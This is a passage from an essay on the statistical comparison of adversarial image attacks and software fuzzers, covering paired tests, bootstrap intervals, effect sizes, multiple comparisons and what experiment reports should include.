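|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 135 | 15 |
| A fails | 25 | 25 |

The 135 images that both solved and the 25 that neither solved can't show which method is better. Only the other 40 can. If the methods were equally good, each of those 40 would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15, in either direction, is

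p = 2 × [C(40, 25) + C(40, 26) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.15

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 40. Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. Equally good methods would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time, so the result doesn't establish B's lead.

An unpaired test, such as Fisher's exact test on 150 and 160 successes out of 200, gives p ≈ 0.28. It ignores that both methods succeeded on many of the same images, so it allows for more chance variation in the difference. If a paper gives only the two success rates, readers can't carry out the paired test, because the same rates could occur whether the methods' outcomes differed on 10 images or on 90.

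At the other two budgets, the success rates alone are enough to show which method is ahead. The evidence for B's 28-image lead at 10,000 queries would be weakest if the methods disagreed on as many images as possible, with only B succeeding on 44 and only A succeeding on 16. Even then, p would be below 0.001. The evidence for A's lead at 100 queries is stronger still. The two curves therefore cross, but the data don't show whether they do so before or after 1,000 queries.

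A p-value of 0.15 doesn't show that the methods are equal either. A bootstrap interval gives a better idea of what the data allow:

1. Draw 200 images at random from the original 200, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep each image's results for A and B together, and calculate the difference in success rates.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

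Here the interval runs from about −1 to +11 percentage points, so B could be slightly worse than A or considerably better. If B's true lead is 5 points and the methods still disagree on a fifth of the images, an experiment would need about 625 images for an 80% chance of detecting that lead at the usual 0.05 threshold.

Someone who has to choose a method now can still prefer B. Arcuri and Briand argue that when two methods require the same resources, a user should pick the one that performed better, whatever the p-value, because she has to pick one. A researcher needs stronger evidence to publish the claim that B is better.

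For a developer who wants to know how vulnerable the model is, the choice between A and B may not matter much. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as broken if any search breaks it. Together, A and B broke 175 of the 200 images, so at most 12.5% are robust at this distance. The better method alone failed to break 20%.

### Chance in the images and chance in the search

The paired test treats the images as a random sample but treats the result of each search's single run on an image as fixed. With another random seed, some of the 40 disagreements might have favored the other search. Research on software testing deals mainly with this variation between seeds, because researchers usually run each method many times on the same program.

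Comparing one run of each method can rank them wrongly. In one pair of runs on the program nm, the fuzzer AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and the fuzzer AFLFast found about 800. Over 30 runs, the medians were about 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast. Arcuri and Briand recommend running each method at least 1,000 times on each problem if computing time allows, and explaining why if there are fewer runs.

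For measured results such as the number of queries, they recommend the Mann-Whitney U-test, which ranks the runs of both methods together and checks whether one method's runs tend to rank higher. The test is unpaired, so it suits independent runs on a single image. With only three runs per method, the probability of complete separation by chance is 2 in 20, so p can't fall below 0.1. *SoK* (2024), a review of fuzzing research, found that 63% of the papers it examined used no statistical test and that another 15% used the U-test with five runs or fewer. It advises ten or more runs.

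Some recent work follows this advice. *RandSet* (2026) compares fuzzers over ten 24-hour runs per program and reports both the p-values that support its method and those that don't, including 0.60 and 0.41 against AFL++ on two programs.

A comparison of adversarial searches usually involves a few runs on each of many images, so its results depend on both the choice of images and the random seeds. Five runs on each of 200 images make 1,000 runs, but these are not independent, because an easy image tends to be easy in all five. The bootstrap should therefore resample images, keeping all the runs on each image together. If the total number of runs is limited, adding images usually narrows the confidence interval more than repeating runs on the same images. A few repeats are still necessary to measure how much results vary with the seed.

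### How large is the difference?

With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so Arcuri and Briand ask for an effect size as well. For successes and failures, they suggest the odds ratio, which compares the number of successes per failure. In the example, B has 160/40 = 4 at 1,000 queries and A has 150/50 = 3, a ratio of 1.33 in B's favour. At 100 queries, the ratio is 6 in A's favour, and at 10,000 it is about 3.2 in B's. (If a method never fails, the ratio involves a division by zero, which adding 0.5 to each count avoids.)

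For query counts, they recommend Â₁₂, the probability that a random run of the first method takes more queries than a random run of the second, with ties counting as half. Suppose A takes 20, 50 and 90 queries in three runs on one image, and B takes 40, 60 and 100. A takes more queries in three of the nine possible pairs, so Â₁₂ = 0.33. This favours A, because fewer queries are better. A value of 0.5 would mean no difference.

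A difference of 1,000 queries is enormous for an image that takes 50 queries and negligible for one that takes 50,000. Â₁₂ has no units, so its values can be compared across such images. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) gives the same reason for preferring standardised effect sizes when an experiment covers several programs.

However, Â₁₂ and the mean can give opposite rankings. Suppose each query of a random search has a 1% chance of success, so that it needs 100 queries on average, while a second search always needs exactly 85. The second search has the lower mean, but random search finishes first in about 57% of runs. The second search is therefore better for an attacker who pays for queries on thousands of images, while random search is better for someone racing to break a single image.

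A comparison of ten methods involves 45 pairs. If all the methods performed equally well and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be 90%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, but Arcuri and Briand advise against it, partly because it gives researchers a reason to leave out weak methods so that the remaining results count as significant. They prefer to publish every p-value and let readers apply a correction if they want one. Readers can only do this properly if the paper includes every comparison.

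### What to report

Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 fuzzing papers and tabulated what each one reported about its experiments. Seventeen papers didn't give the number of runs, and 12 of the 15 with several runs didn't report how much the results varied.

The same approach works for adversarial searches. The left column below lists what a comparison should report. The right column applies that list to Sheatsley and colleagues' table ranking attacks on an ordinary MNIST model, and to their description of the experiment.

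| What to report | Ranking by Sheatsley and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Purpose and measure | Perturbation size at which accuracy falls below 1% |
| Model and images | MNIST model; number of attacked images not in the table |
| Access and goal | Full access; any wrong class |
| Allowed changes | Separate rankings for changed values, L2 and L∞ |
| Tuning | Settings in an appendix |
| Effort | 1,000 iterations; no passes or seconds in the table |
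| Failures | Infinite perturbation size |
| Other measures | No confidence or time to first counterexample |
| Repeated runs | Ten, with the median |
| Uncertainty | No intervals or tests in the table |
| Results per image | Not in the table |
| Common check | All attacks run in one framework |

The gaps affect some conclusions more than others. For example, two versions of PGD rank 48th and 49th for L∞ distance, both with a perturbation size of 0.29. Without intervals, there is no reason to think that the version ranked 48th is better.

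The leading attack for L∞ distance needed a perturbation of 0.22, 8% less than the best established attack. Part of that lead may be luck, as with the 20 settings above, because the attack was picked as the best of 192 using the same results that measure its lead. A test on new images would settle this. For Euclidean distance, the leading attack needed 0.12 and the Carlini-Wagner method 0.24, and luck is much less likely to explain that gap.

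The table doesn't report the number of passes or the time in seconds, so its ranking is unsuitable for choosing a fast method, though speed wasn't the table's purpose. It also leaves out the results for each image, which is a more general problem because readers can't try another accuracy threshold, run a paired test or see which attacks complement each other.

Publishing the logs, the code and the trained models would let readers fill most of these gaps. Reconstructing an experiment from a paper is slow. Carlini and colleagues mention that researchers who re-examined defences from a 2018 conference spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.
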